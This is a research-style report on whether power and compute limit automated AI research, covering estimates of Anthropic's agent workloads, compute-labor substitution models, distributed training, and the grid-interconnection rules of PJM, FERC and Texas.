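Anthropic's monitoring figures allow a rough check on how busy the agents were. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company screened more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If these 30,000 agents made all of them, each agent made one at least every 80 seconds on average. At 50 tokens per second, that would be up to 4,000 tokens per decision. An agent can use that many on a hard problem, but many decisions are presumably short commands, so the average rate may have been below 50 tokens per second.

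The count covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so it leaves out agents on other internal systems, the copies that serve customers, and the computing for experiments that the agents started. It also can't be converted directly into a number of researchers. Anthropic said that Claude, its family of models, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

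An earlier Anthropic project implies a much higher power draw per agent. In April 2026 the company published a demonstration in which nine agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem for a combined 800 hours, with computing that cost about $18,000 (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). That is $22.50 per agent-hour, enough to rent about four GB300s at the median hourly price of $5.45 for new chips. Four chips draw nearly 13 kilowatts, so a megawatt would support only about 80 such agents, a quarter of the number in the low case. At that rate, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need about 380 megawatts.

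The higher figure is probably too high for an ordinary agent, because the $18,000 may reflect retail prices rather than what the computing cost Anthropic. But these agents also ran experiments, which the token calculation leaves out.

### Why experiments need so much computing

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train one model with it and one without it, then compare them. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so promising ideas need further tests at larger scales. A hundred more researchers will produce more ideas, but testing them will take more chips.

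*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for experiments, running AI researchers and training the final models as separate inputs, each of which could limit progress. Moving chips to one use leaves fewer for the others. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. If a campus split 1 GW between the two in that proportion, experiments would get 250 MW, about 27 times what 30,000 agents draw in the middle case.

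### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to computing for research (K) and research labor (L), which together produce research effort (F):

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

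Here γ is the weight on computing. If σ is above 1, labor and computing are substitutes, and the developer can raise research effort without limit by adding researchers, even with computing fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers with computing fixed only brings research effort closer to a ceiling.

Both positions are plausible. Better researchers could design experiments more carefully, drop bad ideas sooner and learn more from small training runs. Skeptics reply that someone eventually has to test the ideas at scale. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organization Forethought, has summarized this debate. In 2025, he and Eth assumed that AI can already do all of AI research and examined whether progress would then speed up on a fixed number of chips. If it would, a project could pull ahead without any new power. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researchers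 published in 2025, AI systems reach superintelligence by improving themselves.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They looked at how much the companies increased their computing per employee in response, and arrived at a σ of 2.58, which makes computing and labor good substitutes.

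That calculation treats a given amount of computing as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But if researchers need to test ideas on models close to the frontier, a larger frontier model makes each test more expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counts experiments instead of computing:

Number of near-frontier experiments = x × research computing ÷ training computing

The factor x is the gain from being able to learn from smaller tests. If researchers can predict the result of a full-size run from a run one-thousandth the size, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

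The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, their staff numbers included people who do no research, and they estimated many wages from job postings and similar sources. They also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

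Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, takes a position between the two. In his model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45. The table shows how much research effort would grow if labor increased but computing for experiments did not. The rows based on σ give labor and computing equal weight, and the third uses σ = 0.5 as an example of moderate complements.

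| Assumption | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.5 times | 13 times |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| σ near 0, their second estimate | no gain | no gain |

The power needed depends heavily on σ. Suppose a developer has 30,000 agents and 300 MW of experiments and wants ten times as much research effort. If σ is 2.58, the developer would need about 25 times as many agents, which would draw around 230 MW in the middle case, and the experiments could stay at 300 MW. If σ is near zero, it would need ten times as many agents and ten times as many experiments, and the experiments alone would draw 3 GW. If it also doubled the size of its frontier model's training run, each near-frontier experiment would take twice the computing, and the experiments would draw 6 GW.

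AI researchers could relax this limit if they became better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. A tenfold increase in x would let the developer run ten times as many useful experiments on the same 300 MW. Whitfill and Wu hold x constant, so their estimates are of little use for a project whose AI gets much better at choosing and interpreting experiments.

### What Anthropic's recent progress implies

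METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and published its findings that November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speedup, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI.

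If that is right, a developer can already make considerably more progress without training on a faster-growing supply of chips. METR also found no sign that computing, data or a lack of new algorithms would hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

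Outsiders have little evidence for checking estimates of this power draw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the deletions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

Training is also only part of a developer's computing use. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting this growth reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress takes 3.5 times as much labor if research computing stays fixed, but only twice as much if research computing also doubles.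 Someone who looked only at labor would credit AI with the whole gain, even though some of it came from more chips and the power to run them.

Estimates of how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress also vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at around five times, while Anthropic's statements imply around 40. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which would be more than enough by Redwood's figure but far too little by Anthropic's. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, since employees gave them in informal polls and one person's productivity gain doesn't carry over to a whole company.

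### Whether the power has to be in one place

Copies of a model can work hundreds of miles apart because they mostly exchange text and code, which need little bandwidth. A rack of 72 GB300s has a design load of about 220 kilowatts with cooling, and in the middle case it runs 720 copies. A developer could therefore place automated researchers at many small sites and use whatever spare power each site has, as long as the model fits on the chips there and the developer can keep it secure. The developer could also pause them when the local grid is short of power. Small experiments can also run at separate sites.

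A large training run is harder to divide. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. Mehboob and Zink (2026), in *PowerScale*, give the time for one transfer as:

Transfer time = 2 × distance ÷ signal speed + size of the update ÷ bandwidth

A model with a trillion adjustable values, stored in two bytes each, produces an update of 2 terabytes. A signal's round trip over 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber takes only about a hundredth of a second, but sending 2 terabytes at 1 terabit per second takes 16 seconds. If the sites sent an update after every 10 seconds of computing and could not compute during the transfer, their chips would be idle more than 60% of the time. Idle chips still draw roughly 25 to 35% of their peak power.

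Sites can exchange updates less often, but their versions of the model then drift apart and may need more training to reach the same quality. Mehboob and Zink's system, PowerScale, is designed to limit both problems. It groups sites by distance and available power. Sites within a group combine their updates often over fast regional links, and each group sends one combined update to a central server without waiting for the others. The server gives less weight to updates that arrive late. As training progresses and the model changes more slowly, the groups contact the server less often.

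Mehboob and Zink tested PowerScale on 100 simulated sites, each with its own location, network connection and power supply. It used up to 3.9 times less energy than methods in which every site reports directly to the center, and reached the same accuracy in about the same time or slightly less. The main test trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition model with only about 11 million adjustable values, on 60,000 small pictures. Other tests used small models for handwriting and for predicting the next letter in Shakespeare. The results support the method's basic logic but don't show that it would work for a frontier model about 100,000 times larger.

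Large developers already split training across a few big sites with much better connections between them. Mehboob and Zink report that Microsoft links data centers in different states to train single models, and that Google spreads its largest training runs over several campuses and metropolitan areas. A project that was refused more power at one campus could therefore add a second elsewhere, though it would need dedicated fiber between them. Replacing a gigawatt campus with hundreds of small sites would be far riskier for training than for running AI researchers.

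### How far a project could go on its present power

In the middle case, a developer with 1 GW could run about 320,000 automated researchers on 100 MW of it, nearly 11 times Anthropic's count. The developer would need no new grid connection and would have 900 MW left for experiments, training and customers.

More copies help only with tasks that the model can do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models research as a set of tasks that depend on one another, some of which only people can perform. With his preferred value for how easily one task can replace another, unlimited copies of an AI that can do half the tasks could raise research output to at most about six times what the human staff would achieve alone. If the AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be more than 350 times. A project whose AI can do only half the tasks would gain more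 from a better model than from another 100 MW of power to run more copies.

Tadepalli also asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff. He answers that it could only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the effective number of automated researchers the chips can run and the ceiling set by tasks that only people can do. Otherwise, new ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and progress slows.

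He estimates from past trends that a doubling of research effort produces 1.07 doublings of the effective workforce (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 doublings of the ceiling (0.60 to 8.22). Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. But his model includes only the computing that runs the researchers, not the computing they need for experiments and training. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, the chance of sustained acceleration on fixed power is lower than 49%.

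A project without new power could still replace its chips with more efficient ones. If leading AI supercomputers keep improving at their 2019–2025 pace, the project would get about 25% more computing per watt each year, a small gain next to the yearly tripling of OpenAI's power. By Greenblatt's formula, a developer that lost such a tripling would have to multiply its research labor by about 2.5 every year to compensate. Expanding from 30,000 agents to 320,000 would cover the loss for at most two and a half years, and for less time if the added copies are less useful. If σ is near zero, the expansion would not cover the loss at all.

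The project could also move chips from serving paying customers to running experiments. If experiments had been using a fifth of its power, giving them all of it would be a one-time fivefold increase, equal to about a year and a half of growth at OpenAI's recent rate. The project would then have to pay for its chips and electricity without income from those customers.

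## Joining the PJM grid: queues, studies and the federal orders of 2026

A 1 GW campus that applied to join the PJM grid in late 2026 would probably wait one and a half to three and a half years for full power, or longer if it needed major new lines. Most of that time goes on construction, which regulators can do little to speed up. PJM, the largest US grid, which serves 67 million people, is also short of power plants, so the campus might face power cuts even after the lines were ready.

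### From the request to full power

The developer first applies to the utility that owns the local high-voltage lines. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) explains that each utility in PJM has its own procedure. Some have special rules for large customers, and Delmarva Power has proposed a separate application process for customers of 50 MW or more.

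The utility then studies whether its grid could carry another gigawatt in the worst hour of the year, even if a line or transformer failed. The answer depends heavily on location. AES Ohio expects 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak, so a 1 GW campus would equal almost a third of its current peak.

If the study finds overloads, the utility draws up a list of new lines, transformers and substations. Other grid users can comment on the list, and PJM checks that the projects won't harm the rest of the network. If several campuses together would overload the regional grid, PJM itself plans a larger project.

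Some customers can apply to PJM directly because their state or utility lets them buy transmission separately from electricity. Their requests enter the same queue as power plants and go through up to three rounds of study.

The contracts come next, and they set how much power the campus gets and who pays for the upgrades. A state commission often has to approve them. The utility then does the construction work, tests the connection and switches it on. PJM's utilities report that many data centers draw far less power at first than they will once they are full, so a campus may not need all its upgrades on the first day.

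| Step | Who does it | Paperwork or steel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Developer and utility | Paperwork | No deadline in PJM's rules |
| Load study and list of upgrades | Utility, with checks by PJM | Paperwork | No deadline; FERC suggests 60 to 90 days |
| Agreement | Developer, utility and often the state commission | Paperwork | About four months at Hawesville, which is outside PJM |
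| Construction | Utility and its contractors | Steel | One to three years to get more from existing lines; new lines can take longer |
| Energization | Utility and developer | Steel | In stages, as the campus fills |

If the study took 90 days, the agreement four months and the construction one to three years, the campus would have full power after 19 to 43 months. This is a rough estimate, not an average of past projects. The construction time comes from two groups that promote equipment for carrying more power on existing lines, such as better conductors and sensors that show when a line can safely carry more current. The data center itself may take only one or two years to build.

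A utility and a state commission that wanted to help could therefore save the developer up to about seven months, but construction would still take one to three years. PJM's ability to help is similarly limited. Its spokesman, Jeff Shields, says in The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* that PJM's planners can influence how quickly they study new projects.

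### Who pays for the new lines

About 10 GW of growth in Dominion Energy's part of PJM, mostly from data centers in Virginia, led to about $12 billion of investment in transmission. The figure comes from Buckeye, an Ohio cooperative that objects to sharing the cost, and FERC repeats it. That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, less than 3% of the $47 billion that Foxconn expects a 1 GW site to cost.

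A developer could easily pay that, but PJM's rules spread much of it over other customers. A utility recovers the cost of local upgrades from all customers in its zone. PJM divides half the cost of the largest regional lines among all zones according to their demand, and the other half according to how much each zone uses the line. If a campus closes early or never opens, the remaining customers keep paying for its lines.

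This makes consumer advocates and state politicians wary of new data centers, including those willing to pay the full cost. FERC has therefore suggested a standard contract that would make large customers responsible for the upgrades they cause.

### Why PJM is also short of power plants

PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030 and attributes 30 GW of that to data centers. Such forecasts can change quickly. ComEd, the Chicago-area utility, recently told PJM to expect an extra 11 GW by 2040, 6 GW more than it had forecast a year earlier. Some of the demand is speculative, since developers can file requests for sites they never build. But PJM's January 2026 update lowered its forecast for the 2030 peak by less than 1 GW.

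T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments* reports that power plants with about 15 GW of capacity have retired in PJM since 2022.

PJM pays power plants in advance for a promise to be available when the grid is strained. It buys these promises at capacity auctions, aiming for enough to limit shortages to one event in ten years. The auction for 2027/28 fell 6,600 MW short of this target, according to Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026). The next auction, held in July 2026 for 2028/29, fell 6,831 MW short. PJM would therefore enter both years with a higher risk of shortages than its standard allows.

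PJM planned to make up for the shortfall with a "backstop" purchase of new capacity, starting on September 30, 2026. According to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*, PJM would offer contracts of up to 15 years and pay an average of at most $555 per megawatt per day. Buying the full 6,831 MW at that price would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

The same price would come to about $200 million a year for a 1 GW campus, or $23 per MWh at full load, which an AI developer could afford. But sellers would have until the 2032/33 delivery year to bring the new plants into service, several years after the campus could have its power lines.

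On September 29, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC suspended the plan until February 28, 2027. It accepted the price cap and the long contracts but doubted that PJM would charge the right customers. PJM wanted to divide the cost among utility areas by their expected growth, and FERC thought this measure might miss large data centers already in PJM's forecast. FERC also questioned a requirement for $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or about $10 billion for the full purchase.

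The Department of Energy supported FERC's position on costs. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* that PJM intended to file a revised plan by October 29 instead of waiting for the hearings to end. In mid-November, Reuters still put the region's shortfall at about 6.8 GW.

FERC has also approved a temporary fast track for power plants of at least 250 MW, which opened on July 31. PJM will accept up to ten requests a year, and a state siting authority has to support each project and its plan to be running within three years, according to Utility Dive. PJM aims to reach a connection agreement within ten months, according to The Electricity Forum's *PJM Opens Fast Track for Large Generation to Ease Transmission Bottlenecks*. A developer that builds its own large plant could use this route with the state's support, but would otherwise have to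 join the ordinary queue.

### The data centers that left the grid on July 22

At about 7:55 a.m. on July 22, 2026, equipment failed on one of Dominion's high-voltage lines in Northern Virginia. The grid's protection systems handled the fault correctly, but control systems at many data centers detected the disturbance and switched the sites to backup power. PJM (2026) puts the lost demand at nearly 4,000 MW. Early reports put it at about 3,100 MW, or 3% of PJM's load at the time.

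Power plants were suddenly producing several gigawatts that nobody was using, so voltage and frequency jumped. According to *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026), sensors from Washington to Chicago recorded the disturbance. Operators restored the balance without a blackout, but PJM counts this disturbance as the third such event in two years. The one in July 2024 involved only about 1.5 GW.

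Each data center's reaction made sense for its owner, since a voltage dip can crash servers or damage equipment. The grid had a problem because so many sites reacted in the same way at once. The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* quotes a statement from Dominion, which stressed that it had not disconnected anyone.

In September PJM proposed a ride-through rule, which would require large computing sites to stay connected during ordinary grid faults. It would apply to both existing and new sites, though PJM has promised older sites a transition plan. A new campus would need power equipment that can tolerate brief voltage dips, and its operator could not decide alone when to switch to backup power.

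In its June order, issued a month before the incident, FERC also asked whether PJM should be able to disconnect large customers remotely in an emergency. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains, already has a rule allowing this. With remote switches, a grid operator could cut off a campus without sending anyone there, although the site's backup generators would still start.

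### What FERC ordered, and what it rejected

FERC became involved because of cases such as Amazon's attempt to take power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant. On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's rules for data centers beside power plants were too unclear to be fair. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* quotes FERC saying that "significant delays" in connecting to PJM had pushed large customers toward such arrangements.

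The order told PJM to offer these customers three new services besides ordinary grid service:

| Service | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network service | Firm supply for its full demand |
| Interim service | Non-firm supply until the upgrades for ordinary service are ready |
| Firm contract demand | Firm supply up to an agreed limit, and nothing above it |
| Non-firm contract demand | Supply up to an agreed limit when the grid has room |

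Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives FERC's example of a 1,000 MW data center beside 900 MW of generation. The data center could buy 100 MW of firm service, and PJM would have to plan lines and power plants for only that amount. If the generation failed, the data center would have to cut its demand by up to 900 MW, because it could not draw more than 100 MW from the grid.

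In April 2026, FERC accepted PJM rules that give power plants built for such sites some faster ways to connect to the grid. According to National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection*, a plant can ask to export less than its full output, skip later rounds of study if it has little effect on the grid, or run at a limited level before its upgrades are finished.

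The wider question of how to connect data centers with no power plant beside them remained open. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had asked FERC to consider standard national rules for this. PJM (2025) warned that a centralized process would bring costs, complaints about delays and other complications that could defeat its purpose, and said that utilities had to stay involved because they own the equipment and know it best.

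On June 18, 2026, FERC issued six parallel orders rather than a single national rule. The orders went to PJM, SPP and the grid operators for New York, New England, California and much of the central United States. Each operator had to explain why its existing rules were adequate or propose better ones. Commissioner David LaCerte says in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) that FERC will dictate solutions if the operators don't find them.

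The order to PJM suggested treating any new customer of 50 MW or more on a high-voltage line as a large load. These customers could apply at any time but would have to pay a nonrefundable fee and disclose similar requests they had made elsewhere. FERC thought the study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. It also wanted utilities to explain any decision to choose a conventional upgrade over equipment that gets more out of existing lines.

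FERC claimed authority only over how the grid operator studies requests to connect and what it charges for transmission. The states still decide who may sell electricity to a data center, on what terms, and where it can be built. A developer could therefore get a quick study under FERC's rules and still fail to get an electricity contract or a building permit.

PJM's board had proposed that new large customers either bring new generation or accept being cut off before others in an emergency. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. PJM kept only a registry of large customers, which it could start on October 12.

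PJM therefore can't cut off data centers before homes in a shortage unless the states set rules for it. Commissioner David Rosner thinks they should, and says in Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* that data centers without critical functions should lose power first. A utility can agree on such terms with a customer, as Big Rivers did with TeraWulf at Hawesville, but a PJM-wide rule would need action in 13 states and Washington DC.

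### One study for plants and data centers

On November 16, PJM asked FERC to let it study power plants and large customers together in a single 12-month process. The new process would have a screening stage and one full study, according to The Vanguard USA. PJM currently studies power plants in three full rounds, which it says take about two years.

A joint study could avoid unnecessary construction. If a new plant and a new data center are close together, much of the plant's output never has to cross the wider grid, but separate studies might each call for upgrades without accounting for the other project. PJM also expects the joint study to show which upgrades data centers cause, so that states could bill the data centers directly. Infobae's *El mayor operador eléctrico de Estados Unidos propuso reducir a un año* (2026) reports that projects would have to put down money earlier and that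 those ready first would go first.

The proposed process may be slow for data centers. Most now go through a study by their local utility, which has no fixed length but can be short if the grid has room. PJM proposes a one-year study with periodic application windows, whereas FERC had suggested 60 to 90 days with applications accepted at any time. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, warned PJM's board in October that combining the studies could lengthen delays.

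PJM expects to open the first window in late November 2027, because it must first make enough progress on its current queue. A campus that applied then would get its results in late 2028 and, after one to three years of construction, have full power between late 2029 and late 2031. A developer in a hurry would probably do better to sign with a utility before the new process starts. FERC has said its reforms should not disrupt existing agreements and should leave reasonable time to finish those close to completion.

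A customer with its own power plant can currently subtract the plant's output from its grid use and pay for less service. Under the same filing, PJM would allow this for only 50 MW, with some exemptions. A 1 GW campus with a large gas plant would have to use one of the new services instead.

Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the different rules that other regions have chosen. New England's grid operator wants customers with firm service to bring new power supply. SPP already has a 90-day study for large customers, but proposes that its other customers pay no more than $25 million of the upgrade costs for a 1 GW campus. If upgrades cost $1.2 billion per gigawatt, as in Dominion's area, the developer would pay almost the full amount. That would suit an AI company willing to spend about a billion dollars to connect sooner.

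FERC had not ruled on these proposals when Holland & Knight wrote on December 1. PJM asked for a decision within 120 days and wants its new services to start on March 16, 2027.

### Connecting sooner by accepting cuts

Non-firm service can let a campus start sooner because much of the grid's capacity is idle outside the year's peak hours. A campus that cuts its demand in those hours doesn't add to the peak, so it may also need fewer upgrades.

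Researchers at Duke University produced the estimate of 76 GW of spare capacity that Ostrovsky cites. The estimate assumes cuts that would leave a campus running at a constant 1 GW with no grid power for 22 hours a year, or at half power for 44 hours. The 76 GW is about two and a half times the growth that PJM expects from data centers by 2030, but it covers the whole country. It also includes spare generation regardless of whether the lines near any particular site could carry the power.

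The power cuts would cost the developer little. A 1 GW campus has room for about 320,000 GB300 chips, which would earn about $1.7 million an hour at the median rent of $5.45 per chip per hour. Losing 22 hours a year would cost less than $40 million, while connecting a year earlier would add 8,760 hours of computing.

Training runs can handle planned power cuts because they save their progress regularly and can resume from there. Automated researchers can pause too, and a method like Mehboob and Zink's might let some training shift to other sites. Chatbot users expect quick replies, so a campus that serves the public would need to keep some chips running or send the requests elsewhere.

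Batteries could cover short cuts. Running the whole campus for four hours would take 4 gigawatt-hours of storage, or 2 gigawatt-hours if the operator paused half the load. Batteries would also help the site ride through voltage dips like the one in July. A long heat wave or cold spell would be harder to cover, because many of the year's cuts could fall within a few days, leaving little time to recharge. Diesel generators can run for longer, but their air permits may limit their hours.

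A developer can also pay others to make the cuts. Google is funding a program in PJM in which the company Voltus will pool up to 100 MW of equipment and flexible demand from homes and businesses. A 1 GW campus would need ten programs of that size to offset its full load.

PJM's proposed penalties are probably a bigger worry than the cuts. Customers on the new services would have to show they can reduce demand within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second. A campus that relied on the service for its full gigawatt would lose about $5 billion in rent during 120 days without power, more than 100 times the cost of a year's cuts. Lenders may therefore be reluctant to finance a site on these terms until operators have shown they can respond reliably.

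FERC notes that flexible customers' demand changes so quickly that they may need extra studies, which could use up some of the time they hope to save. Commissioner Judy Chang wanted a minimum charge so that sites buying little firm service would still pay for the grid they rely on.

Interim service also lasts only until the upgrades are ready, and upgrades can be late. SPP limits its version to seven years to encourage customers to arrange permanent supply. SPP has also proposed a cheaper option for sites that need no new upgrades, but it would cut their power to zero whenever the local price rises above $25 per MWh. That threshold is below the $30 to $40 that smelters look for, so a campus on those terms might be switched off for much of the year.

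## Texas: a very long queue, a new state law and the governor's pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's main grid until regulators had audited them. Until then, Texas had been one of the most welcoming states for large AI campuses. Sites that already had approval could carry on, and so could sites with their own power plants, until a second order in September also held up environmental permits. The audit was still unfinished in early December.

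### Why developers went to Texas

The ERCOT grid lies entirely inside Texas and has only weak links to other states, so most of FERC's authority over electricity doesn't apply there. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) oversees ERCOT and the utilities, and the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues air permits. A developer therefore deals mainly with agencies of one state government, whereas PJM answers to FERC and has to work with 13 states. This makes approval quicker when the state's politicians want growth, but it also allows one governor to hold up many projects.

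Texas has plenty of cheap gas, and the west of the state has strong wind and sun. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* adds that the state's reputation for lax regulation has helped developers who build their own gas plants.

### The Stargate campus at Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, in West Texas, has eight buildings. The developer Crusoe began construction in June 2024, and OpenAI was using the first buildings by September 2025. Oracle, which rents the computing to OpenAI, told investors on September 10, 2026, that it had delivered six buildings (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Epoch AI puts those six at 618 MW of IT power and estimates that the last two came online around November 1, which would bring the campus to 824 MW. Oracle hasn't confirmed that date.

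The campus took about 29 months to go from groundbreaking to 824 MW. Colossus 2 reached 946 MW in about 16 months with the help of its own turbines.

Including cooling, the Abilene campus needs roughly 1.0 to 1.15 GW. Crusoe planned about 360 MW of on-site gas turbines, which required a state air permit. They could supply about a third of the full load, so the campus depends on the grid for the rest. The project benefited from starting construction a year before Texas passed its law on large customers and two years before the governor's order. A developer starting a similar project in late 2026 would face both.

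### How 474 GW of requests built up

ERCOT told the Texas Senate in July 2026 that large customers had asked to connect 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers. ERCOT's record hourly demand, set on July 22, was 91,089 MW, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The queue was more than five times that record. Its data centers accounted for about 427 GW, nearly three times the 152 GW that S&P Global forecasts for the whole United States in 2030.

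One planned campus can appear in the queue several times. A developer that wants 1 GW may not know which utility can serve it first, so it applies for three sites and builds on whichever gets power soonest. ERCOT then receives 3 GW of requests for 1 GW of chips. Other applicants have land but no tenant, and hope that a place in the queue will attract one. Both strategies make sense when applying costs little and applying late could mean losing a year of computing.

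Texas officials don't believe the total either. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said in April that the forecast was higher than the growth he expected, and PUC chairman Thomas Gleeson said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". Neither gave a figure for how much would be built.

The consultancy McKinsey finds that planned US data centers add up to nine times its 2030 demand case. At that ratio, developers would build about 47 GW of the Texas requests. S&P Global forecasts that US capacity will grow by about 90 GW between March 2026 and 2030. If Texas took a third of that growth, it would add 30 GW, or 7% of what developers have requested. Both estimates depend on uncertain forecasts of demand for AI, but they suggest that developers will build only about a tenth of the queue this decade.

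ERCOT's own screening has removed a smaller share. It put 362 projects totaling 191.8 GW into the first group for study and left out 373 totaling more than 300 GW, according to preliminary September figures in KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). Some of the excluded developers disputed the result. The remaining projects would still need about twice the state's record demand, so many of them must also be speculative, or at least have much too optimistic dates.

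### What Senate Bill 6 requires

Texas tried to shorten the queue with Senate Bill 6, which took effect on June 20, 2025. The table lists the parts of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* that matter most to a large AI site.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Size | The connection rules cover new or expanded sites above 75 MW; the PUC can lower the threshold |
| Study fee | At least $100,000 for the first screening study |
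| Duplicate requests | The customer must disclose similar requests in Texas that might lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one |
| Land | The customer must own or lease the site, or have another legal right to it |
| Money | The customer must make a financial commitment toward new transmission and contribute to the cost of its connection |
| Backup generators | In a shortage, ERCOT can have the site start them or cut its demand |
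| Emergency cuts | Sites connected after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility cut their load |
| Existing power plants | ERCOT and the PUC must review most deals in which an existing plant directly supplies a new large site |

The disclosure rule covers only requests in Texas. A developer with one request there and another in Ohio doesn't have to mention the Ohio request, even if it intends to build only one campus.

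The PUC sets most of the amounts. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* describes the PUC's first proposal. Customers would put up $50,000 per MW as security and later pay a nonrefundable fee of the same size, with the remaining security counting toward the fee. For a 1 GW site, that is $50 million, or about 0.1% of what Foxconn estimates such a site would cost. According to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026), the PUC dropped the nonrefundable fee in September 2026 and gave developers more time to start drawing power.

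A rich AI developer could easily put up $150 million to hold places for three sites. Finding suitable land for all three would probably be harder. The law is therefore likely to discourage small speculators more than large companies that apply in several places.

### Emergency cuts and backup generators

When ERCOT expects a shortage, it can first pay customers of 75 MW or more to reduce their demand, with at least 24 hours' notice. The law excludes customers that already cut back when prices rise, as many bitcoin miners do.

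If the shortage gets worse and ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, ERCOT can have the utility order a site to start its backup generators or reduce its load. This clause covers only generators that can't export to the grid and can meet at least half of the site's demand. It doesn't override pollution rules, so a campus that had used up the hours allowed by its diesel permit would have to cut its computing instead.

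The last step is firm load shed, in which utilities disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from failing. Utilities must be able to include the newer large sites in these cuts. The law exempts critical industrial customers and gas facilities but has no general exemption for data centers. FERC refused PJM a similar power over new large customers.

The equipment also lets utilities switch off a large campus within minutes. The law provides for this in grid emergencies, so a government that wanted to stop an AI project for other reasons would need a different legal basis.

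### Deals with existing power plants

Senate Bill 6 sets deadlines for reviewing deals that move an existing power plant's output to a data center beside it, like the disputed one between Amazon and Talen at Susquehanna. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effect of the move once it has the information it needs. The PUC then has 60 days to approve the deal, reject it or add conditions. If the PUC does not act in that time, the deal goes ahead.

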